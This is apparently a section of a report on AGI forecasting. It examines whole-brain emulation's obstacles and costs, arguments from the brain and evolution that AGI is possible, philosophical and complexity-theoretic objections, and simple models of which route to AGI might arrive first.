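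Independent researchers objected to the word "upload". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked for evidence of known brain signals, such as the activity that tracks which way a fly is facing, and noted that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies called for agreed definitions and tests. Philip Shiu, who led the earlier fly model, worked on Eon's virtual fly and owns shares in the company. He and four others wrote the 2025 report, which discloses his shares.

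Researchers at the University of Washington responded with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, left the worm's wiring fixed, and trained artificial networks to link the two. The fly walked, although a worm has no legs. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain model inside a virtual animal is correct, because the trained networks may be producing the walking.

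In the published peer reviews of *The digital sphinx*, the reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. One wanted to see the worm's connectome replaced with a random network. Another pointed out that worms also produce rhythmic movements, so their wiring might have helped. The experiment also differs from Eon's system, in which the brain model chooses between actions and someone set the links by hand. Shuffling the fly's connectome in Eon's system would be a more direct test. If the shuffled fly still found its food and groomed itself at the right times, the wiring would have contributed very little.

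### How synapses change

A connectome maps a brain's wiring at one moment, but learning changes synapses over minutes, hours and days, and the map does not show the rules that govern those changes. This may be the most serious problem for emulation as a route to AGI. An emulation with fixed synapses would have the same limitation as a language model with fixed parameters.

Researchers know some of the rules that govern how synapses change strength. In one of them, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. But different types of synapse follow different rules, and chemicals such as dopamine can change those rules. Lasting memories also depend on cells making new proteins, which has been shown even in larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the field still largely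 cannot track how neurons change their shape and connections.

Errors in a learning rule can also accumulate. If an emulation starts with a synapse 5 per cent too strong, the error may stay small, but if its learning rule makes the synapse an extra 1 per cent stronger every day, the synapse will be about 38 times its correct strength after a year. Real brains have ways of keeping synapses in balance, and an emulation would have to reproduce them. Checking this would take weeks of observations, but most large recordings last minutes or hours.

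One reply is that researchers don't need to watch every synapse change. If the rules depend on the type of synapse and the proteins in it, researchers could work out those rules in small animals and in living human tissue left over from surgery. A scan that showed the relevant proteins would then indicate which rule applies where. Expansion microscopy has already shown more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. This reply seems the most promising, but it assumes that a manageable number of proteins is enough, and Schons acknowledges that it might take hundreds.

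A more modest reply is that an emulation could be useful without forming lasting memories. After an operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but his intelligence remained normal. An emulated specialist might do a good deal of skilled work by working for a few hours, writing notes and starting again from the original scan the next day. However, Molaison could still learn new motor skills, so his brain was still changing in other ways, and his case does not show what would happen to a brain in which every lasting change had stopped.

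The minimum standard on Zanichelli and colleagues' website requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, several types of cell and realistic timing. It does not mention plasticity, so a model could meet it and still be unable to learn. Schons includes plasticity among the essential components in his own essay, which seems the better standard for AGI.

Synaptic change also affects how much computing power an emulation needs. Level 4 of the roadmap may still be enough if a simple rule can summarise what proteins do. If the emulation has to track the proteins themselves, it belongs at level 7 and needs a hundred million times more computation than level 4.

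### The Human Brain Project's record

Researchers in the field have a poor record of predicting their progress. *The fly in the digital machine* (2026) reports that the Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a promise to simulate a human brain within a decade and attracted about $1 billion in funding. In 2014, about 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project, and it ended in 2023 without reaching its goal.

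Its founder, Henry Markram, had previously started the Blue Brain Project, which shows part of what went wrong. Blue Brain eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail, but it began before large connectomes existed, so its software had to infer the wiring. The software placed model neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those whose branches came close, and removed connections until the density looked right. The result statistically resembled a cortex but wasn't a copy of any particular animal's. Many different model settings can produce similar activity, so even a good match with recordings could not show that the model worked the way a real cortex does.

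One failed project does not show that emulation is impossible, and researchers now have tools that Markram lacked. Mapping has gone much better than modelling. The cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 in recent work on small animals, and the fly connectome is complete. It seems reasonable to give some credit to forecasts about mapping small brains and to be much more sceptical of dates for a working emulation of a mammal's brain, especially from people who are raising money. Schons is more careful than Markram was. He guesses that a human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

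Eon's next target is a mouse brain within two years, according to *The fly in the digital machine*. At the speed assumed in Wellcome's plan, imaging one in that time would require 50 electron microscopes running continuously. Proofreading the neurons and recording what they do would take additional work.

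## Whether any route must exist

Anyone who gives a median date for AGI assumes an even chance that some way of building it will work by then. Forecasters rarely defend this assumption. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs Bostrom's book as an argument with seven premises, the first of which is that superintelligence will probably arrive within decades or centuries. But scaling, new ideas and emulation all face serious obstacles, and it is not obvious that any of them must succeed.

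The usual answers start from the human brain, which already does what AGI is supposed to do, and from evolution, which produced the brain without a designer.

### The brain as an existence proof

The simplest argument has two premises:

1. Human brains do general cognitive work.
2. Human brains are physical systems that obey ordinary physical laws.

The human brain is a physical system, and it does general cognitive work, so a physical system can do such work. Few people dispute either premise. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not require an impossible amount of matter or energy.

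The existence of the human brain makes it very plausible that AGI is possible in principle, but it doesn't give us a practical way to build it. It doesn't even show that an ordinary computer could have general intelligence, since a brain is not an ordinary computer. The Sun similarly shows that nuclear fusion is possible, but it relies on gravity that no power station can reproduce, and physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without producing a commercial plant.

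The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that knowing something is possible is little help in predicting when or how people will achieve it. People watched birds for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane, and the aeroplanes that worked had fixed wings.

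### Chalmers's emulation argument

A prediction needs stronger premises, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offered two sets of them. His emulation argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulated human brain would be an AI.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, AI will exist before long.

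Chalmers defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a slightly lower bar than AGI as defined here. He defines a "machine" as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no good reason to make an exception for the brain. The premise that an emulation would be an AI is true almost by definition, because an emulation has to approximately reproduce a person's behaviour.

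The claim that people will be able to emulate a brain is much less secure. Chalmers supports it partly by pointing out that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it could simulate any machine, including a brain. This only shows that emulation is possible in principle. On the 2008 roadmap's figures, tracking individual molecules in a brain would take about 10<sup>25</sup> times the power of today's fastest supercomputers. Chalmers also points to steady progress in understanding biological machines, with no limit in sight. That is evidence that emulation is feasible in practice, but mapping brains has so far gone much better than modelling them.

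Even someone who accepts all the premises learns little about when AGI would arrive. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, so the argument is compatible with AGI arriving in 2300. Possible obstacles include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, and he doesn't claim that any of them is unlikely.

He based his own forecast on other considerations. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, by 2040, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong.

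### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument does not depend on copying anyone:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical processes and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do this, people will be able to produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something gets in the way, AI will exist before long.

The reasoning is that engineers can plan, whereas evolution has no foresight, so engineers should be much faster at producing intelligence. Chalmers acknowledged that a critic could reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or a great deal of luck.

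Shulman and Bostrom examine in detail the possibility that evolution produced intelligence by luck. They separate two versions of the argument from evolution. In one, a blind process found intelligence, so it can't be very hard to find, and engineers will probably find it too. In the other, engineers could run evolution again on fast enough computers. Both versions assume that human-level intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

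The version of the evolutionary argument about engineers also assumes that they are good at finding what evolution found. Evidence for that has to come from outside evolution, such as from the record of AI research. Someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need the argument, since clever people might solve problems that evolution never could.

### Why human existence says little about luck

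Suppose there is a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. Or suppose the path is so treacherous that only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both cases, everyone who wonders how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, so our own existence doesn't show which case is true. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Similarly, you couldn't estimate the odds of winning the lottery by surveying the guests at a dinner for lottery winners.

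Bayes' rule makes the point more precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | easy) / P(evidence | hard)

If the evidence is only that intelligence evolved on the observer's own planet, both probabilities are 1, and the odds do not change.

Not everyone would calculate the probabilities this way, because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

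Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of some class of observers, such as everyone God created. Before seeing her room number, she gives heads and tails equal probability. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so seeing one should make her about 99 per cent confident of heads (100/101). Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she also treats her existence as evidence that there are many observers. She therefore starts by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and the low number brings her back to even odds.

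The self-sampling assumption (SSA) does not change the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies them by about 10<sup>1000</sup>, because that many more planets would contain observers like humans. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh a factor that large. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves should become certain that it is real. A forecast of AGI should not depend on this assumption alone, so other evidence from the history of life matters too.

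The selection effect does not weaken the emulation argument. About eight billion human brains now exist, and neuroscientists can study them however improbable the first one was. Language models likewise learn from text that people have already written. The effect matters most for the hope that engineers could find general intelligence from scratch because evolution did.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

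The selection effect guarantees that intelligence appeared among human ancestors but doesn't extend to other branches of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore much better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than human existence is.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use separately from humans. The crow family's last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving this sort of intelligence from a primitive nervous system is therefore probably not extraordinarily hard, at least on Earth.

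The remaining gap is between crows and humans. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations for clever animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or there may be one more hard step between crows and humans. The third possibility is that the wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and its many clever descendants all inherited it. Convergent evolution cannot rule out this third explanation, because nervous systems evolved only once in Earth's history.

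The absence of other human-level species does not prove that the last gap is hard to cross, because the first species to cross it may stop others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user, so intelligent observers might usually find themselves alone even if the gap is easy to cross.

The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled what observers should expect to see if evolution must complete *n* such steps in order. Among the planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is:

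(t/T)<sup>n</sup>

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce intelligent life and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so intelligence appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the habitable period. If seven hard steps were needed, about a fifth of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so this early. If twenty were needed, only about 1 per cent would. Dozens or hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. The model also implies that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

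However, the model constrains the number of hard steps much more tightly than their difficulty. Hanson imagined someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, in a world where people only hear about the successes. Even a lock that normally takes a million years will have opened within the hour in every case they hear about, usually after 12 to 18 minutes, so it will look no harder than a lock that normally takes ten hours. Carter himself concluded from the timing that intelligence is probably rare. If it usually evolved much faster than it did on Earth, humans would probably have appeared earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a star. He therefore thought the typical time was probably far longer.

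How hard AI is to build also depends on which stages of evolution needed luck. Engineers can skip the origin of life, since they already have electricity and computers. If only the early stages needed luck, intelligence could be very rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to engineer. The animal evidence makes it less likely that evolution needed great luck to get from the first nervous systems to the brains of crows, which restores a good part of the evolutionary argument. It is much weaker evidence against luck in the last step to human intelligence, or against hidden advantages in the first neurons.

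### The cost of repeating evolution

The other version of the argument needs enough computing power to run evolution again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate this from the number of neurons that evolution had to work with. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. Giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10<sup>24</sup>, and another factor of ten allows for all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time:

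10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>9</sup> × operations per neuron per second

A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second. Models that lump neurons together might need only one per neuron, and the most detailed might need 10<sup>10</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom give a total of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, although the per-neuron figures they list put the lower end at about 10<sup>34</sup>. Cotra's evolution anchor, spread over a year, comes to slightly less than 10<sup>34</sup> operations per second.

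In 2012 commodity computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, computing power would take about 107 years to grow from today's 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>34</sup>. But evolution was an inefficient way of producing intelligence, since it also selected for traits like resistance to parasites and kept repeating mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom write that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. Saving 10 would cut the wait to about 40 years, and saving 25 would bring the lower estimate within the power of a phone. However, the estimate leaves out the computing needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. And if intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck, engineers would have to simulate many planets. These uncertainties make the calculation a poor guide to the date.

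### Gödel, tacit skill and the Chinese room

Critics have also tried to show that no computer could match a human mind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961 from a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could follow. Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence that such a set cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a human can see that the sentence is true, and concluded that the human mind must be more than a machine following rules.

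The Gödel sentence for a set of rules is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could simply see that rules complicated enough to describe a human mind are consistent. A computer can also prove that if its rules are consistent, the sentence is true, which is usually as much as a person can establish. Skilled work hardly ever depends on recognising such sentences, and a machine could leave some truths unproved and still be excellent at mathematics.

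The physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, ordinary computers might never match a person, even by emulating a brain. But Chalmers points out that Penrose still considers these processes physical, so people might be able to build a device that uses them.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI research, objected that much human skill is tacit. An experienced driver knows when to brake without consulting a list of rules, and may be unable to write one. This objection was strong against programs made of explicit rules, and later experience supported it, but it is much weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus later argued that a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do, an argument closer to current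 ones about world models.

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle assumes that the program performs well, and this report defines AGI by how well a system does cognitive work, so AGI could still arrive even if he is completely right. His argument may matter a great deal to whether an emulated person would have a mind, but it gives no reason to expect the emulation to do cognitive work badly.

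Chalmers considers the most important remaining objection to be that some non-physical part of the mind might affect behaviour. If nobody could reproduce its effects, human-level AI might be impossible. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way a machine could not copy.

### Complex systems

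In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the similarly sweeping conclusion that nobody will be able to engineer AGI, but they don't appeal to anything non-physical. They argue that human intelligence depends on a complex system whose parts and interactions keep changing and which never settles into a stable pattern. Mathematicians, they say, have no models that predict such systems well over long periods, and a computer can only run mathematical models.

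AGI does not require a perfect model of a particular person. Such a model is probably out of reach, because tiny errors in an emulation could grow until it made different choices from the original. But an emulation could still be useful without matching those choices. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but it can produce a realistic year of Parisian weather. Similarly, an emulated accountant could make different everyday choices from the original and still do the accounts.

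Their argument is stronger against systems that learn from data, because a fast-changing world may stop resembling the training examples. How much this hurts a system is an empirical question, and the answer varies by task. Human conversation was one of their main examples of something machines would not master. The book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and language models have since become very good at conversation, though not perfect.

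### Is learning from data intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation and that a program for it could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find the program by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of situations and human behaviours, drawn from a distribution D. For each situation s, some set B<sub>s</sub> of the possible behaviours B is human-like. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

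Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of guessing at random. If there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The program only has to beat this by ε(n), where n measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success meets the same condition.

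Van Rooij and her colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. She knows that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and she has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that most experts believe have no fast solution.

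Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Someone trying to solve Perfect-vs-Chance could run it several times on her examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed; otherwise she would conclude that none did. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if that problem has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

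Van Rooij and colleagues extend this argument to AGI by saying that real developers face a harder task than the imaginary engineer, since their data are messy and they want to do much better than chance. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that systems that seem to are "decoys" that rigorous tests would expose. In their view, learning one ability at a time would not help, because a tractable way of combining the abilities would also solve the intractable problem.

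Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D changes its meaning. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the learning method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

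The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Sudoku shows how much structure can help. Solving it on grids of any size is NP-hard, but a computer can solve a newspaper puzzle almost instantly.

Guerzhoy also shows that replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would not change the proof's mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do so years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

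People can carry out algorithms whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. This does little to repair the proof, because a human colleague without the key could not predict the encrypted message either, and nobody would call her unintelligent for that. Guerzhoy suggests that the learning task might become much easier if the training data included the algorithm's intermediate steps or code.

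This reply seems to refute the claim that AGI has been proved intractable. It does not show that machines can learn human-level cognition, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. A learner needs suitable inductive biases (built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others), and perhaps nobody will ever find the right ones for AGI. Imitating people is also different from matching their skill. AlphaZero surpassed human chess players without learning from their games, so a theorem about imitation would not automatically apply to every kind of learning.

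### What each objection would rule out

The objections differ in how many routes they threaten. The table takes each one at face value.

| Objection | Main target | Would language models fall short of AGI? | Would emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-physical mind steers behaviour | All machines | Yes, if nobody can reproduce its effects | Yes, on the same condition |
| Lucas on Gödel's theorem | All machines that follow rules | Yes | Yes |
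| Penrose on quantum processes | All ordinary computers | Yes | Yes, unless it ran on hardware that used those processes |
| Dreyfus on tacit skill | Programs made of explicit rules | Not for this reason | No |
| Searle's Chinese room | Understanding | No | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | All computer models of the mind | Yes | Yes |
| Intractability of learning | Learning human-like behaviour from data | Yes | No |

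The intractability theorem does not apply to emulation, because researchers would copy a brain's structure instead of working backwards from a person's behaviour. In practice, however, they would still have to infer many properties of neurons and synapses from recordings, and someone could try to prove that this is intractable too. Such a proof would need to show that real neurons are among the hard cases, just as a proof about language models would need to show that human behaviour is among them.

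None of these objections is a strong reason to think AGI is impossible. But the arguments on the other side do not show that a workable route must exist, let alone that one will succeed this century. The brain shows that physics allows general intelligence, and the animal evidence makes it less likely that designing it takes extraordinary luck. Every route could still be too difficult or expensive for people to complete in the next few centuries. A careful forecaster should give that outcome some probability of its own, even if she thinks AGI is almost certainly possible in principle.

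## Which route would come first, and how their chances combine

Most people who have compared emulation with other kinds of AI expect emulation to arrive much later. They are probably right, but only if progress in AI continues. Emulation is most likely to come first if that progress stalls.

### When an emulation might arrive

Schons's guess of the late 2040s for a human emulation assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, then emulate a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion. The human emulation would cost tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. He allows for an error of up to 50 years, which would move the date to nearly 2100. The budget also looks low, since he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

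He expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data on many brains and without any one person's memories or personality. They might still do skilled work and count as AGI. Copying a particular brain would take longer.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". Its article describes the report that Schons led, and one of that report's co-authors works at the institute, so this is hardly an independent opinion. Metaculus users expect a longer wait. In October 2025, the estimate from 173 forecasters on the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073.

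AI might shorten the wait. Schons doubts that it will do so dramatically, because the work involves dozens of sequential steps, chemical reactions can't be rushed, and people need years in a laboratory to acquire the necessary skills. A 2026 LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, suggests that AI could help more. It predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, with emulation unlikely to arrive first. But superintelligent AI could trace neurons and design experiments at almost no cost, and a human emulation might then take only another year or so. Six months would be very optimistic, since researchers would still have to work out how neurons change, test the result on a mouse and then scan a person.

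Metaculus users are again much more doubtful. In November 2025, they gave a 1 per cent chance of human mind uploading within five years of AGI, on a question written by will_aldred (2024). The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because uploading usually means copying a particular person, and AGI may not become superintelligent straight away.

### The cost of running an emulation

Even a working emulation might be a poor substitute for other AI. The memo estimates that one would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to the H100, an NVIDIA processor that many AI companies use. At the central figure of 20,000 chips and $2 per chip per hour, running it would cost about $40,000 an hour. Memory is the main constraint, because the emulation needs constant access to the state of every synapse. That state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes, and one chip holds 80 gigabytes.

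These figures are not quite consistent. Holding 3 to 5 petabytes at 80 gigabytes per chip would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so the central figure presumably relies on compressing the data. The memo's author worked with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices. The author calls the estimates in the appendices rough, and the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

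Even with an error of that size, emulation would cost far more than its competitors. The memo assumes that a senior professional costs $200 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, the work a human does in an hour would still cost $8,000, or 40 times as much. A language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation that took three hours to write the same document at human speed would cost $120,000. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model.

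Running costs don't determine which route comes first, because a laboratory could demonstrate an emulation that nobody could afford to use. Those costs should also fall. If hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper every year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, $40,000 will become $200 in about 13 years, well before the late 2040s. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of $7,620 for an hour of the first emulation's experience, with a range from $138 to $381,000. But ordinary AI would also run on the cheaper hardware, so an emulation would probably still be the more expensive way to do a given piece of work.

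### Emulation with AI's budget

By the memo's count, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation, and funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The big technology companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure for 2025 was several times what Schons's human emulation would cost. According to the memo, spending that much on emulation would make it arrive sooner, but probably nobody will do so before AGI.

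More money would buy thousands of microscopes to run side by side, but it would not make neurons in a dish mature in less than one to three months or let researchers safely skip the mouse stage. Such delays add up to years rather than decades, so most of the wait that Schons expects must come from missing equipment, data and knowledge, some of which money can buy.

Researchers could learn how neurons change with experience by growing them, stimulating them and measuring the results. By the memo's estimate, a million of these measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, so the cost of this route is very uncertain. A large budget also doesn't guarantee success, as the Human Brain Project's failure shows.

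### Koene's hedge

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Randal Koene (2024) of Carboncopies argues that people should work on emulation in case the present approach fails. He starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected effective compute to grow more than ten-billion-fold during the 2020s, largely through gains that companies can make only once. Developers can raise the price of a computing cluster from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion, but no economy could support another increase like that. They can switch to specialised chips only once, and they will find the easiest improvements to algorithms first. After the early 2030s, growth would be several times slower. Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI would probably arrive by about then, and that if it didn't, it might be a long way off.

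Koene is interested in the second possibility. If a trillion-dollar cluster doesn't produce AGI, an even larger one would probably cost more than hiring people to do the same work. Developers would then need new insights, which might have to come from the human brain. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because he thinks intelligence depends on how the brain's different algorithms work together. He wants to test a theory about that by following a single thought from beginning to end through the circuits of a scanned brain.

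This is a better argument for studying brains than for expecting an emulation. Once we understood how the brain's algorithms cooperate, engineers could build the same cooperation into ordinary AI, and the first AGI would come from the new-ideas route. The missing insight might also have nothing to do with brains. More than two years after Koene wrote, AI systems are still improving quickly, so the failure he wanted to guard against has not happened yet.

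He is right, though, that emulation's prospects depend on what happens to AI. Suppose someone gives emulation a 2 per cent chance of coming first, and thinks this can happen only if no other AGI has appeared by 2045. She puts the chance of no other AGI by 2045 at 25 per cent. If no other AGI has appeared by then, her estimate for emulation should rise to 2/25, or 8 per cent.

### Would emulation research speed up ordinary AI?

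The LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses Bostrom's point that emulation work would help brain-inspired AI first to argue against the research. An emulation has to get many things right, from the electrical behaviour of single neurons to the slow changes behind long-term memory, and some are much easier than others. Researchers will therefore be able to run useful parts of a brain well before anyone can run a whole one, and AI developers will be able to use those parts or the methods for making them. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist says the team hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

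Emulation researchers could try to avoid this by copying only fast electrical signals and ignoring how neurons learn. The resulting emulation might behave like a person for half a minute, but it couldn't form new concepts, so it would be of little use. They could also use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge of the brain, but that would add abilities that didn't come from a human brain and show AI developers how to do the same.

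The post concedes that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have managed to emulate. The LessWrong memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Both could be right, since the memo is about a modest investment and the post is mainly about a project that nearly succeeds. One commenter agreed with most of the post but thought mapping whole brains would do more good than harm.

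If the spillover is large, emulation is even less likely to come first, because a team close to succeeding would be helping its competitors succeed before it.

### A race with constant chances

A simple model shows how much a slow route can gain from luck. Suppose AI succeeds at a rate of *a* per year and emulation at a rate of *b*, and neither affects the other. If one of them succeeds in a particular short period, the chance that it is emulation is b/(a + b). If neither succeeds, the race continues on the same terms. So over the whole race:

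P(emulation first) = b/(a + b)

With rates of 10 per cent a year for AI and 1 per cent a year for emulation, the chance that emulation comes first is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Counting in whole years gives 8.3 per cent, plus a 0.9 per cent chance that both succeed in the same year.

A constant rate flatters emulation, which has practically no chance of succeeding next year. Suppose it can't succeed for the first *d* years and has a constant rate after that. AI must then fail throughout those years, which has a probability of e<sup>−ad</sup>, so the formula becomes:

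P(emulation first) = e<sup>−ad</sup> × b/(a + b)

The table keeps emulation's rate at 1 per cent a year.

| AI's yearly rate | Years before emulation can succeed | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 20 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 6.1% |
| 1% | 20 | 41% |

The last row describes Koene's scenario, in which AI has stalled. Someone who gives that scenario a 20 per cent chance, and otherwise gives AI a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year, should give emulation about a 9 per cent chance of coming first. Nearly nine tenths of that 9 per cent comes from the stalled scenario.

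In October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1.3 per cent chance of coming first, down from 1.5 per cent in December 2024. The rules, given in an older copy of the question, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, require a functioning, lasting and sane emulation that arrives before any other digital system with most core human abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question is void.

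That last rule excludes most of the slow futures in which emulation has a good chance. Applying it to the mixture above, with 2026 as the starting year, lowers emulation's chance from 9 per cent to about 3. The forecasters' 1.3 per cent is therefore compatible with a noticeably higher chance that the first AGI, whenever it comes, will be an emulation.

### The chance that at least one route works

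In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that many possible routes make it more likely that at least one will succeed. He wrote in The Conversation that several should succeed eventually, though nobody knew which would be first. The reasoning is correct, but how much each extra route adds to that likelihood depends on how the routes are related.

Suppose that, by some date, scaling has a 50 per cent chance of working, new ideas 30 per cent and emulation 5 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.3325, so the chance that at least one works is 66.75 per cent. Other relationships give different totals:

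| How the routes are related | All three routes | Without emulation |
|---|---|---|
| The less likely routes work only if scaling works too | 50% | 50% |
| Independent | 66.75% | 65% |
| No two routes can both work | 85% | 80% |

The total is at least the chance of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the chances, so the same three estimates are compatible with anything from 50 to 85 per cent. Leaving out emulation lowers the figure that assumes independence by only 1.75 points, because emulation affects the total only if both of the other routes fail.

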